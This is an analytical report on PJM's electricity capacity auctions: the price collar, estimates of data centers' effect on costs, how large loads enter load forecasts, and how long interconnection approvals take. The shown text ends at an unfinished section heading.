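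There is better evidence that the ceiling is too low to pay for many new plants. In Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, staff of New Jersey's utility regulator compared the ceiling with several cost estimates:

- PJM estimated that a new gas turbine needs $663 per MW-day in its first year and a combined cycle plant needs $813. These figures include what the plants could earn from selling energy.
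- After subtracting those earnings, the consulting firm Brattle's lower estimates ranged from less than $200 to slightly more than $350. Its higher estimates ranged from nearly $400 to more than $500.
- Brattle also estimated what investors would require if they expected cheaper plants to bring prices down later. That range was $633 to $3,040.

The $325 ceiling would cover only Brattle's lower estimates. The uncapped price of $554.72 would cover the higher ones too, but only if investors expected it to last. The auction guarantees the price for one year, and a gas plant takes decades to pay off. PJM has also proposed a backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new capacity. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, told clients that a limit of $555 per MW-day for that purchase was probably too low by itself to get more combined cycle plants built at current costs.

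New and upgraded generation fell in each auction with the collar, from 2,668 MW to 524.7 MW. The timing makes the collar's price ceiling a weak explanation for the decline. PJM says that a plant had to apply for a grid connection years earlier to be ready by June 2027, so developers decided whether to apply before capacity prices rose and before the collar existed.

Supporters of the collar also question who would receive the higher payments, since PJM pays old and new plants the same clearing price. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that only 7% of projected capacity payments through 2033 would go to new supply. Three companies, Constellation, Vistra and Talen, sold 29% of the capacity in the July 2026 auction and will receive about $4.75 billion. That total would have been about 70% higher if all their capacity had cleared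 at the simulated price of $554.72.

For the years through May 2029, the evidence favors the price collar's supporters. Removing the collar would have added 76.8 MW of capacity for 2028/2029. For 2027/2028, accepting all 809.6 MW offered above the price ceiling would have closed only about an eighth of the gap.

The collar's effect on plants that could open in the 2030s is harder to judge. A developer deciding now cares about prices over the plant's life, and may reasonably expect governments to cap them again whenever they rise. PJM calls this a "credibility trap": high prices are supposed to attract investment, but they also lead to political intervention that makes investors doubt future prices. The simulations can't measure this effect because they use offers from sellers who already knew about the collar.

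### How the monitor estimates the cost of data centers

Monitoring Analytics estimates data centers' effect by rerunning each auction with their load removed from the peak forecast and the plants and their offers unchanged. The reliability requirement falls, the demand curve shifts left, and the auction clears at a lower price. The monitor attributes the difference between the actual cost and the rerun cost to data centers.

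Part of the removed load is "embedded" load, the monitor's term for data centers that PJM's ordinary forecasting method already captures. Most of the rest comes from large load adjustments, which PJM adds to the forecast based on what utilities report about big new customers. The table's figures come from Monitoring Analytics, and each cost is rounded separately.

| Delivery year | Embedded load removed | Added load removed | Total load removed | Cost without data centers | Cost due to data centers | Share of actual cost |
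|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 3,273 MW | 4,654 MW | 7,927 MW | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion | 63.5% |
| 2026/2027 | 4,101 MW | 7,892 MW | 11,993 MW | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45.1% |
| 2027/2028 | 4,053 MW | 13,018 MW | 17,071 MW | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 39.6% |
| 2028/2029 | 5,034 MW | 16,436 MW | 21,470 MW | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 38.2% |
| All four | | | | $34.3 billion | $29.4 billion | 46.2% |

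The megawatts for different years should not be added together, because a data center in one forecast is usually in the next one too.

Data centers raised the cost of the auctions far more than they raised the amount of capacity PJM bought. According to Lahvis and colleagues, including data centers increased the cost by 174.3% for 2025/2026, 82.1% for 2026/2027 and 65.5% for 2027/2028, but increased the capacity bought by only 1.7%, 0.7% and 1.0%. Most of the $23.1 billion that data centers added across the three auctions therefore went to higher prices for capacity that PJM would have bought anyway, which is why Monitoring Analytics calls the result a "wealth transfer".

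### Why removing a little load can cut the price sharply

Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW of accredited capacity and sellers offer 100,250 MW at low prices. The demand curve has the same proportions as the one for 2025/2026, the last auction without a collar. The maximum price, assumed to be $400 per MW-day, applies up to 98.9% of the requirement. The price falls to a middle value, assumed to be $160, at 101.6% and reaches zero at 106.8%.

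The supply of 100,250 MW is halfway between 98,900 MW and 101,600 MW, so the price is halfway between $400 and $160:

($400 + $160) ÷ 2 = $280 per MW-day

Now remove 3% of the load. The requirement falls to 97,000 MW, so the middle price applies at 98,552 MW and the price reaches zero at 103,596 MW. Supply has not changed, but it is now on the lower part of the curve:

$160 × (103,596 − 100,250) ÷ (103,596 − 98,552) = about $106 per MW-day

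The region still buys all 100,250 MW, but the price falls by 62%, which cuts the annual cost from $10.2 billion to $3.9 billion.

The 2025/2026 rerun is similar. Monitoring Analytics removed about 5% of the forecast peak, and the cost fell by 63.5%.

The result is different if the region starts with a large shortage. If sellers offer only 95,000 MW, the price stays at $400 after the 3% reduction because supply is still below 98.9% of the requirement. The load has to fall by almost 4% before the price begins to drop. PJM also started with a large shortage in its last two auctions, but the reruns still show a large saving because the monitor removed about 10% of the forecast peak for 2027/2028 and 13% for 2028/2029.

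A price ceiling can limit how much load growth raises auction costs. In February 2025, the monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reran the 2025/2026 auction with a 5% higher peak forecast. With a maximum price of $325, the cost rose from $14.7 billion to $16.1 billion. Under the higher maximum that PJM had proposed before its agreement with Shapiro, the cost would have been about $24.8 billion.

### How reliable is the $29.4 billion estimate?

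The reruns assume that power plant owners would have made the same offers without data centers, which is unlikely over several years. Owners would have expected lower prices, and some would have closed old plants or sold their capacity elsewhere. This would have reduced supply and made the price higher than in the rerun, so the method probably overstates how much data centers added to costs.

This problem is less serious for 2025/2026. Owners made their offers in July 2024, when the most recent auction had cleared at $28.92, so they had not yet seen high prices. By the July 2026 auction, they had seen three high prices in a row. Some of the coal plants that converted to gas, or the gas plants that returned to the auction, might have closed if the region had no data centers.

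It also matters that Monitoring Analytics removes data centers that already exist. PJM had enough capacity to serve many of them for years, and they pay for capacity like other customers. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), forecasts of future data centers raised prices by 61% in the 2027/2028 auction, while existing and committed ones added just 4%. (The two figures add up to about the monitor's 65.5% increase in total cost, so they probably describe cost and not price.)

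A rough calculation also suggests that existing data centers by themselves had little effect on that auction. Removing their 4,053 MW of embedded load would lower the requirement by about 3,750 MW, but PJM would still be more than 2,700 MW short and the price would stay at the ceiling. But the same is true of any other 4,053 MW of load, including homes and factories, because the shortage is larger than the resulting drop in the requirement.

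The case for singling out data centers rests on PJM's forecast, which attributed to them about 30 of the 32 gigawatts (GW) of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Because the forecast measures growth, it supports blaming new data centers more than old ones. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, makes a similar distinction in its proposal that new data centers bring their own power plants. It expected the effect of embedded load to remain even under that requirement, the American Public Power Association reported in 2025.

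The three auctions cost $47.2 billion in total, and the monitor attributed $23.1 billion of that to data centers, including existing ones. The headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's article incorrectly attributes $47 billion in costs over three years to data centers that nobody has built. These figures don't show how much of the forecast load will appear.

The price collar has an even larger effect on the estimates. In the table, the cost due to data centers fell from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion even though the load removed almost tripled, because the price ceiling limited how much data centers could add to the actual cost.

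Lahvis and colleagues also report the monitor's results without the limit on prices. In that case, data centers would have increased the cost by 278% for 2026/2027 and 283% for 2027/2028. Combined with the monitor's figures for the total cost without the collar, these percentages imply:

| Delivery year | Cost due to data centers, with the collar | Cost due to data centers, without the collar |
|---|---|---|
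| 2026/2027 | $7.3 billion | about $14.2 billion |
| 2027/2028 | $6.5 billion | about $19.5 billion |

The collar also seems to make the auctions without data centers more expensive. Based on the uncapped figures, those auctions would have cost about $5.1 billion and $6.9 billion without the collar, compared with $8.9 billion and $9.9 billion with it. The likely reason is the collar's floor, which keeps the price from falling below roughly $177 to $180 per MW-day even when there is plenty of capacity. Monitoring Analytics supported the $325 maximum but opposed the floor.

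The $29.4 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much data centers added to auction costs under the rules PJM used, assuming the same plants were available. It is a poor measure of their contribution to the shortage, because the shortage grew while the annual dollar estimates fell.

### Other causes of the 2025/2026 price increase

A substantial part of the increase was not due to data centers, according to the monitor's rerun of the auction. Without them, the 2025/2026 auction would still have cost about $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's $2.2 billion. The average price would have been about $110 per MW-day, compared with $28.92 the year before.

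That would have been close to the $116.30 average that Monitoring Analytics calculated for PJM's auction prices before 2025/2026. By this estimate, the other causes brought the price back up from an unusual low, and data centers pushed it well above the historical average.

Total cost rose partly because more customers were paying the auction price. The utility serving the Dominion zone had previously supplied its own capacity outside the auction but returned to it for 2025/2026. Across PJM, self-supplying utilities' commitments fell from 34,584 to 13,185 installed MW. The two auctions' total costs are therefore hard to compare.

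Retirements removed about 54 GW of generating capacity from PJM's region between 2011 and 2023. New gas plants replaced much of it while demand was flat, but PJM had little surplus left when data center growth accelerated. Between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions, installed generating capacity inside the region fell by a net 5,000 MW.

PJM also changed its accreditation method for 2025/2026. It had rated plants such as gas turbines by their individual history of breakdowns. The new method accounts for the risk that many plants fail at the same time, for example in severe cold. PJM estimated that this and related rule changes removed about 2,600 MW of accredited supply, or 1.9% of what it bought in the auction.

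Such a change can greatly affect the price. In the example above, adding 1.9% to the supply of 100,250 MW would lower the price from $280 to about $143. The example doesn't estimate the effect on the actual auction, where the new method also changed the requirement. PJM argues that the old ratings overstated the plants' reliability, and that using the new method earlier would have revealed the approaching shortage sooner.

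Monitoring Analytics objected to several other rules that kept existing capacity out of the auction:

- PJM did not count two power plants that it was paying to stay open for reliability.
- It rated gas, coal and other thermal plants by their summer output, although they can produce more in winter.
- It did not require some types of plants, such as wind and solar farms, to make offers.

PJM changed two of these rules for 2026/2027. Langbein (2025) reports in *2026/2027 BRA Auction Results* that PJM offered the plants it was keeping open, with 1,637 MW of accredited capacity, and required wind, solar and hydroelectric plants to participate. The installed capacity on offer rose by about 7,100 MW, but accredited capacity fell by 500 MW because many of the added plants had low ratings and PJM had lowered the average rating of gas plants. The price still rose to the ceiling. The rule changes did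 not offset the growth in load, though the shortage would have been larger without them.

The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated how different rules and assumptions affected the 2025/2026 auction in a series of reports, including *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024). It warned that the results of separate scenarios are not strictly additive. Because the demand curve is so steep, either removing data centers or restoring lost supply could have prevented much of the same price increase, so adding the two savings would count part of the money twice.

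So the monitor can be right that prices would have been much lower without data centers, while its critics are right that other causes mattered. Todd Snitchler, head of the Electric Power Supply Association, a trade group for power producers, argued in Utility Dive that focusing narrowly on data centers distracts from broader problems with the grid. *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis* (Allsup, 2025) describes a similar debate over whether data centers caused the shortage or accelerated one that was already coming. The view that they accelerated it has some support for 2025/2026, since supply was shrinking before most of the forecast data centers existed. It fits the later auctions less well, because the data center load in PJM's forecasts grew by 13,543 MW between 2025/2026 and 2028/2029, about twice the final shortfall.

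## Load records and forecasts: how much data center demand is real

In the forecasts behind PJM's capacity auctions, data center load rises from 7,927 MW for 2025/2026 to 21,470 MW for 2028/2029. The latest meter readings, which PJM (2026) published in May, total 8,167 MW for July 2025 in the four utility zones with data. Data centers would have to add about 13,300 MW in the three years after those readings to match the 2028/2029 forecast.

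PJM could still be short of capacity if much of that growth failed to appear. The July 2026 auction ended 6,831 MW below the reliability requirement, which corresponds to about 7,270 MW of peak load. With everything else in that auction unchanged, the shortage would disappear if data centers used about 14,200 MW:

21,470 MW − 7,270 MW = 14,200 MW

Reaching that level by summer 2028 would take growth of about 20% a year from July 2025. The forecast implies about 38% a year.

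### How a data center enters the forecast

PJM forecasts most of its load with econometric models. For the 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) used an electric vehicle projection from S&P Global and, according to Power Magazine, economic projections from Moody's Analytics. These models can miss a new customer that uses as much power as a city, so PJM also asks utilities what load they expect.

Each July, PJM asks utilities to report load changes of 50 MW or more that it may not know about. The utilities reply in September, and PJM publishes its forecast in January. PJM calls the additions it accepts large load adjustments.

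Rules that PJM (2026) put into effect on June 30 require more evidence than before. Utilities must report each project's owner, location and expected opening date, and whether the developer controls the site and has permits. They must also report the customer's financial obligations, such as minimum payments and exit fees.

A project can count in the years covered by a capacity auction only if it is "firm". The customer must have made a financial commitment, such as posting collateral, and the project needs at least one of the following:

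- An electric service obligation, in which the customer commits to build the facility and pay for its electric service.
- A construction commitment, which means that the utility is building the necessary equipment or has put it in its capital plan, and the customer has contributed to the cost.
- A long-term commitment for power supply from new or existing plants.

PJM had already applied a similar test to the 2026 forecast. Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, explained how PJM's planners reduced the utilities' requests. Suppose that a utility reports a firm data center with a capacity of 1,000 MW. PJM assumes that it will use 70% of its capacity, unless the utility has evidence for a different figure:

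1,000 MW × 0.70 = 700 MW

PJM also assumes that the data center will take at least 36 months to reach that level. If its use grows evenly over 36 months, it will have added about 233 MW after one year and 467 MW after two.

Without a firm commitment, the same project usually added nothing to the forecast before 2030. After that, PJM counted half of the 700 MW, and often reduced the result again to fit national forecasts of data center growth. Mooney reported that the non-firm requests far exceeded what those national forecasts could support. PJM estimated that it had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025 and could expect up to about 30 GW of growth by 2030.

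PJM treated utilities differently. It accepted the non-firm total from American Electric Power (AEP) because AEP had already reduced its requests by more than half. PJM counted all of Dominion Energy's modeled demand as firm because Dominion had signed contracts for at least that much. Four utilities owned by Exelon assumed that data centers would take five or eight years to reach full use, while PJM required only three.

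In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, objected to the "widely varying standards" that utilities used to decide which data centers to report. It also argued that the utilities' combined requests far exceeded national forecasts. PJM's reductions in November did more to address the size of the requests than the inconsistent standards.

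### One project, several requests

A developer planning one data center may ask several utilities for power and choose the site that can get it soonest. Each utility receives a genuine customer request. PJM has no connection queue for large customers (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026), so it depends on the utilities to identify duplicate requests.

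For example, a developer might plan one 600 MW data center and request service in three utility zones. At 70% utilization, each utility would report 420 MW. The three reports would add 1,260 MW to the forecast, although the developer intends to use only 420 MW.

Under the 2026 rules, utilities must ask customers about their other requests for power, including those outside PJM's region. If a customer requests 420 MW for the same project at each of three equally likely sites, PJM would count a third of each request, or 140 MW per zone. It can give more weight to a site that already has permits or financing. If a utility says that a request may be a duplicate but doesn't give the number of sites, their locations and the megawatts involved, PJM removes the request. A customer's failure to answer also counts as evidence that its request is a duplicate.

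Estimates of how common duplicate requests are vary widely. RTO Insider cites a former Google senior director's warning that there could be five to ten times as many connection requests as data centers built. That warning covers requests in general, not duplicates in PJM's forecast, which excludes many requests.

In June 2026, Dominion Energy had about 70 GW of large-load requests, nearly three times its zone's record peak demand (Dominion Energy, 2026). About 25 GW had projected connection dates through 2031, and the company was still studying the rest. It was receiving another 2 to 3 GW of requests each month.

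Duplicate requests should affect long-range forecasts more than recent auctions. Utilities must ask about duplicates when a project has no service obligation or construction commitment, and such projects rarely qualify as firm. A developer is less likely to pay deposits and sign contracts at three sites for one data center than to request power at all three. A firm project can still open late, use less power than expected or never open.

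PJM can also count a project twice without a duplicate request, for example when a new factory appears in both the economic projections and a utility's report. For that reason, PJM left Duke's manufacturing request and an electric vehicle battery plant in ComEd's zone out of the 2026 adjustments. PJM can avoid double-counting existing data centers by removing their past electricity use from its main model's data and forecasting them separately, but in 2024 it did not yet have the hourly records to do this.

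### The January 2026 forecast

PJM's stricter review helped lower its forecast for the next few years. Bloomberg Law's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026) reported that PJM had lowered its forecast peak for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW. PA Environment Daily (2026) reported a reduction of 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, for summer 2028.

In its revised load forecast for summer 2026, PJM attributed a reduction of 0.7% to large loads, 0.5% to the economy and 0.1% to electric vehicles. Large loads therefore account for a little more than half of that year's cut, so an overstated AI boom would explain only part of it.

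PJM had held the 2027/2028 auction a month before the new forecast came out, so the forecast did not change the auction price. According to PA Environment Daily, the lower forecast cut the published shortfall for that year by more than half, from about 6.6 GW to about 2.6 GW.

PJM used the new forecast, which was 4.4 GW lower after one round of stricter review, in the July 2026 auction. The auction fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement. Without the cut, the requirement would have been about 4,100 MW higher and the shortfall close to 11,000 MW.

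PJM raised its forecast for later years. It now expects its summer peak to grow by 3.6% a year to about 222 GW in 2036, up from 3.1% a year in the previous forecast. In the 2025 forecast, described in PJM's *Planning*, the peak took 15 years to reach 220 GW. In August 2026, PJM projected that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

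R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* treats the lower near-term forecast as evidence that PJM's check for financial commitments works. If a project has no commitment, PJM moves its assumed opening date beyond the next three years. That seems a reasonable explanation for the near-term cut, but the rule also makes the rest of the forecast harder to interpret. Excluding uncertain projects before 2030 and including half of them afterward produces low early growth and high later growth, whatever developers plan.

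The long-range forecast also depends on places with little experience of data centers. Dominion's share of the large load adjustments falls from 62% in 2026 to 36% in 2030, while that of PPL Electric Utilities, in Pennsylvania, rises from less than 2% to 13%.

### What PJM's meters show

PJM's total metered load grew by 3.7% in 2025 and by 2.5% in the first half of 2026. Those increases average about 3,300 MW and 2,300 MW across all hours. Growth slowed during 2026, from 3.1% in the first quarter to about 1.8% in the second, based on the monitor's figures for each period.

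The data center load in the auction forecasts grew faster than that. It rose by 4,066 MW between summer 2025 and summer 2026, by another 5,078 MW for 2027, and by another 4,399 MW for 2028. If data centers had drawn the additional 4,066 MW around the clock, that alone would have raised PJM's average load by more than 4%.

This comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that data centers are opening more slowly than the auction forecasts assumed. Total load varies with the weather and includes homes, offices and factories, whose use may have fallen. Data centers also don't always run at their peak. In January, PJM had already lowered its forecast of large loads for summer 2026 by roughly 1,100 MW, so a smaller increase would not surprise its planners.

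Peak load is even harder to interpret. According to Monitoring Analytics, the highest hourly load rose almost 5%, from 148,890 MW in 2024 to 156,256 MW in 2025. But the 2011 peak was already 154,095 MW, and hot or mild summers have since moved the peak up and down by several thousand megawatts. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026) forecasts a peak of about 147,500 MW for the coming winter, which would be a winter record, but that peak will also depend on the weather.

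### The May 2026 accuracy report

PJM's accuracy report avoids much of this problem because it compares forecasts with readings for large loads. The forecasts below are PJM's from January 2025, and the actual figures are the July 2025 peaks that utilities reported to PJM.

| Zone | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +593 MW (+11.9%) |
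| AEP (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −35 MW (−2.0%) |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 546 MW | 623 MW | +77 MW (+14.1%) |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW | −34 MW (−11.8%) |
| These four zones | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | +601 MW (+7.9%) |

PJM's forecast was about 8% too low, and almost all of the difference came from the Dominion zone. The forecast also included 169 MW in four other zones. Three of those supplied no historical data, and PJM withheld the figure for the fourth, Baltimore Gas & Electric, because it would reveal a single customer's use. Actual load would have exceeded the total forecast even if none of the 169 MW had appeared.

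Dominion's result deserves particular weight because its zone had about two-thirds of the measured load. The company's data center load peaked at 4 GW in 2025, according to the director of its data center practice (Blackwell, 2026). Electric cooperatives serve other data centers in the zone. With so much existing load, Dominion can check its assumptions about utilization and growth against years of records.

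The readings also support an older forecast. The monitor counted 7,927 MW of data center load in the July 2024 auction for 2025/2026. A year later, the four zones reported 8,167 MW. The figures may not cover exactly the same facilities, but they are close enough to suggest that most of the load behind that auction's price increase was real.

One year of data is much less useful for judging the forecast for 2028. PJM made the January 2025 forecast only six months before the readings, when most of the data centers in it were probably running or close to opening. The 2028/2029 auction used a forecast made two and a half years ahead. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that large data centers can often arrive within 12 to 24 months, so many of those expected in summer 2028 didn't need to be under construction when PJM made its forecast.

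The data has other limits. Boyd (2026) explains in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that utilities supply the historical readings and that PJM's forecasts may include more than data centers. The readings come from places where data centers are already common. Zones without published readings account for about a quarter of the large load adjustments PJM expects in 2030.

### Lower forecasts in autumn 2026

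On September 29, 2026, 12 utilities presented their requests for the 2027 forecast. In *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, Howland (2026) reported on November 3 that utilities had lowered their large-load forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM's backstop procurement could shrink as a result, from an initial target of 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW.

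A lower load forecast reduces the reliability requirement, and with it the shortfall that the backstop is meant to cover. The analysts' estimate therefore gives a rough idea of how large the reductions might be. The target would fall by 6,170 MW. If it changes by the same amount as the reliability requirement, and PJM needs 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak load, the forecast peak would have to fall by:

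6,170 MW ÷ 0.94 = about 6,560 MW

That is about 4% of PJM's forecast peak for 2028/2029, but 31% of the data center load in that forecast. The calculation assumes that the whole reduction happens in a single year and that supply does not change. The 630 MW figure is the low end of the analysts' estimate ("as little as"), and PJM had not adopted it as a target.

A utility may lower its forecast because customers have canceled or postponed projects, or because the projects no longer have enough evidence behind them to count. The last possibility matters because this was the first round of requests under the new rules. *Updated Large Load Adjustment Request Template* (Mooney, 2026) introduced a form that separates existing loads from planned ones and requires more information about each. Some projects could have dropped out of the forecasts even if their developers' plans had not changed.

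PJM still has to turn the requests into a forecast, with help from the consulting firm Charles River Associates. Bobbio (2026), PJM's principal economist, said PJM's board had asked for more outside review, along with state review and checks for duplicates. Stover and Patria (2026), of Charles River Associates, described a forecast for 2027 through 2047 that combines information on individual projects with analysis of the wider market and includes a range of uncertainty.

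PJM's *Manual 19* (2026) illustrates how PJM will combine these figures. Suppose that the consultant expects 8,000 MW in a utility's area, with a range of 6,000 to 11,000 MW, and that the total is 9,000 MW after state regulators' feedback. The result depends on what the utility submits:

| Utility's submission after PJM's adjustments | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 MW, inside the range | Average of 10,000, 9,000 and 8,000 | 9,000 MW |
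| 13,000 MW, above the range | Average of 9,000 and 8,000 | 8,500 MW |
| 5,000 MW, below the range | Average of 9,000 and 8,000 | 8,500 MW, or 5,000 MW if the utility prefers |

Under the rule in the last row, PJM can reduce a high submission without the utility's consent but needs that consent to raise a low one, so the autumn reductions will probably carry over into the 2027 forecast. The rule protects better against inflated forecasts than against forecasts that are too low, such as Dominion's for July 2025.

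Unless PJM postpones the auction for 2029/2030, it will close about a month before PJM publishes the 2027 forecast in January.

### Was the shortage overstated, or is demand only delayed?

PJM has lowered its near-term forecast once, and the utilities' latest figures point to another reduction. Along with the modest growth in total load, this is fairly good evidence that the auctions for 2027/2028 and 2028/2029 assumed too much data center load. But even if data centers grow only half as much from July 2025 as those auctions assumed, PJM would still have a shortage for 2027/2028, assuming the auction's other inputs are right. Data centers would use about 12,600 MW in summer 2027, and the shortage would disappear only if they used about 10,000 MW or less.

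If data center demand grows half as much as assumed, it would reach about 14,800 MW in summer 2028. That is close to 14,200 MW, the level at which PJM would have enough capacity, so whether there is a shortage could depend on a moderate forecasting error.

July 2025 readings showed that data centers with power connections were using more electricity than PJM had expected. This is more persuasive evidence that demand is only delayed than PJM's higher long-range forecast or the new requests that Dominion receives every month. Neither of those is strong evidence, because PJM's treatment of uncertain projects pushes growth into the 2030s, and requests cost developers much less than data centers do.

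A delay would still help. Xie and colleagues estimate that new power plants and transmission lines typically take three to seven years, so two extra years could allow some to open before the data centers do. But PJM would eventually need that capacity, and canceling new plants because of a lower 2028 forecast could recreate the shortage later.

The 2027 forecast will be the first useful test of whether demand has been delayed or has disappeared. If PJM lowers its figures for 2028 but keeps those for the early 2030s, the change will be consistent with a delay, though PJM's rules could produce the same pattern. Following individual projects would be a better test. Utilities now report each project's opening date and contract status, so PJM can check whether projects missing from the near-term forecast return with later dates or disappear. It could publish the totals without identifying customers.

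Meter readings will take longer to arrive but will provide stronger evidence. PJM plans to publish an accuracy report every May, and the schedule below assumes that the format stays the same. The last column also assumes that other load and the supply of capacity match those in each auction.

| Summer | Data center load in the auction forecast | Metered load in four zones | Expected publication | Load at which PJM would have just enough capacity |
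|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7,927 MW | 8,167 MW | Published May 2026 | – |
| 2026 | 11,993 MW | – | May 2027 | About 12,000 MW |
| 2027 | 17,071 MW | – | May 2028 | About 10,000 MW |
| 2028 | 21,470 MW | – | May 2029 | About 14,200 MW |

Data center load would have had to grow by 47% in one year to reach the 2026 figure. A reading near 12,000 MW in the May 2027 report would make the later forecasts more credible. A reading near 10,000 MW would support the view that PJM bought capacity for data centers that were not yet there, but it would take readings for 2027 and 2028 to show whether they were only late.

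## Interconnection records: how long new plants wait for approval

A developer that applied to PJM in April 2026 to connect a new power plant will probably get an interconnection agreement around May 2028, just before the 2028/2029 delivery year begins. This estimate assumes PJM's studies take as long as those for the previous group of plants. Construction usually takes years after that, so the new plants can do very little to reduce the shortages in the 2027/2028 and 2028/2029 auctions.

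### One plant's path through the process

Suppose a developer applied to connect a new 600 MW gas plant in Cycle 1, the first group of new applications under PJM's current rules. *Cycle 01 Application Reminders* (Nestel, 2026) lists what the developer had to provide by April 27, 2026: a signed agreement to pay for the studies, a study deposit, a readiness deposit, proof that it controls the site, and technical data about the plant. The developer can lose the readiness deposit if it withdraws.

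PJM aims to report any gaps in the application within 15 business days. The developer has 10 business days to fix them, and PJM takes up to 15 more to accept or reject the application.

Accepted projects go through three study phases. After each phase, developers must either meet further requirements, such as another deposit, or withdraw. PJM's engineers add all the plants in the group to a computer model of the grid. They check whether the plants would overload any lines, whether equipment could withstand the current from a short circuit, and whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. When developers withdraw, the engineers remove their plants from the model and run the studies again.

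The studies also determine which grid upgrades each developer must pay for. For example, three plants might need a $60 million upgrade, with each developer owing $20 million. If one developer withdraws and the other two plants still need the upgrade, it is $20 million short of funding. PJM uses forfeited readiness deposits to cover such shortfalls.

The deposits do not always cover the cost when developers withdraw. *Cycle Schedule Update* (Lauver, 2026) reports that the last withdrawals from Transition Cycle 1, an earlier group of plants, left a shortfall of $173 million, against $133 million in forfeited deposits. PJM therefore refunded none of the deposits, and the remaining $40 million presumably falls on the developers that stayed.

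At the last decision point, the developer must post security for the full cost of its upgrades. The developer and the company that owns the transmission lines then sign the interconnection agreement. If one developer in the group refuses to sign, PJM may have to repeat the studies for the others.

### How long each stage takes

The dates below come from PJM presentations by Shoemaker (2025), Militello (2025), Krizenoskas (2026) and Militello (2026), all titled *Cycle Schedule Update*, and from FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026). The application review is for Cycle 1, and the other stages are for Transition Cycle 2, the group before it.

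| Stage | PJM's schedule | Actual dates |
|---|---|---|
| Application review | 90 days from April 27, 2026 | 154 days, with Phase 1 set to start on September 28 |
| Phase 1 and first decision | Study results by October 31, 2025 | July 7 to December 2, 2025 (5 months) |
| Phase 2 and second decision | Study results by June 5, 2026 | December 3, 2025 to July 7, 2026 (7 months), with results on time |
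| Phase 3, last decision and agreement | Finished by February 26, 2027 | Started July 8, 2026 (almost 8 months planned) |

The three phases add up to nearly 20 months. Adding the same number of days to September 28, 2026, gives the estimate of May 2028 for Cycle 1. PJM expects to finish that cycle in 2028.

Some projects can finish sooner. PJM planned to begin negotiating agreements with "accelerated" projects in Transition Cycle 2 on June 8, 2026, right after Phase 2. On the same timetable, accelerated projects in Cycle 1 would begin negotiations around the end of August 2027.

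PJM has mostly kept to its recent dates for individual stages, but it has missed its earlier targets for whole cycles. *What Can Be Done To Add Generation to the Grid More Quickly?* (Khan, October 2024) projected that PJM would finish Transition Cycle 1 in mid-2025 and Transition Cycle 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Developers in Transition Cycle 1 had until January 9, 2026, to sign their agreements, about half a year later than planned. Transition Cycle 2 is running about five months late.

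Withdrawals caused part of the delay in Transition Cycle 1. Its last decision point opened on September 22, 2025, with 130 projects. PJM then ran two more rounds of studies as developers dropped out, and posted the final results on May 15, 2026.

### How the backlog arose

PJM used to study plants in the order developers applied. *Grid Transmission Evaluation for Solar Deployment and Data Center Growth* (Sheth, Patel and Sajeev, 2025) describes three successive studies, with developers able to withdraw between them. The upgrades a plant needed depended on the plants ahead of it in the queue. When one of those dropped out, another developer could become responsible for its upgrades, and PJM had to revise the later studies.

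By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn projects totaling 77.6% of the 609,262 MW they had put into the queue since it began, according to Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor. The monitor argues that such projects delay viable ones by taking up places in the queue, raising connection costs and creating uncertainty.

Applications also surged in 2020, when developers submitted 690 projects, about twice the yearly average for 2015 through mid-2023. Almost four-fifths of those projects were renewable.

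In November 2022, FERC accepted PJM's plan to study projects in groups. PJM began the transition in July 2023, after working through enough of the old requests (PJM, 2025). Under the new "first-ready, first-served" approach, a developer keeps its place by meeting deadlines for money, land and permits, and applying early no longer gives it priority over others in its group.

PJM divided the old requests into three groups. An expedited group had 26 GW, Transition Cycle 1 had about 45 GW, and about 100 GW was eligible for Transition Cycle 2. Meanwhile, PJM stopped taking new requests for study. The pause lasted four years, according to *More than 800 generation projects seek to connect to PJM* (Zhang, 2026).

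The groups shrank quickly once developers had to commit money. The starting totals and end-of-2025 figures come from the monitor, whose count for Transition Cycle 1 is somewhat lower than PJM's.

| | Transition Cycle 1 | Transition Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed at the start | 312 projects, 40,650 MW | 647 projects, 78,451 MW |
| Still active in autumn 2025 | 130 projects, 19,353 MW | 450 projects, 45,601 MW |
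| Still active at the end of 2025 | 14,897 MW | 30,542 MW |
| Status in 2026 | 76 signed agreements, about 13 GW | 270 projects studied in Phase 2 |

*Cycle Schedule Update* (Lambert, 2026) lists the signed agreements and five more, totaling 536 MW, that PJM filed unsigned with FERC. About a third of the megawatts in Transition Cycle 1 therefore reached an agreement.

### Is the queue growing?

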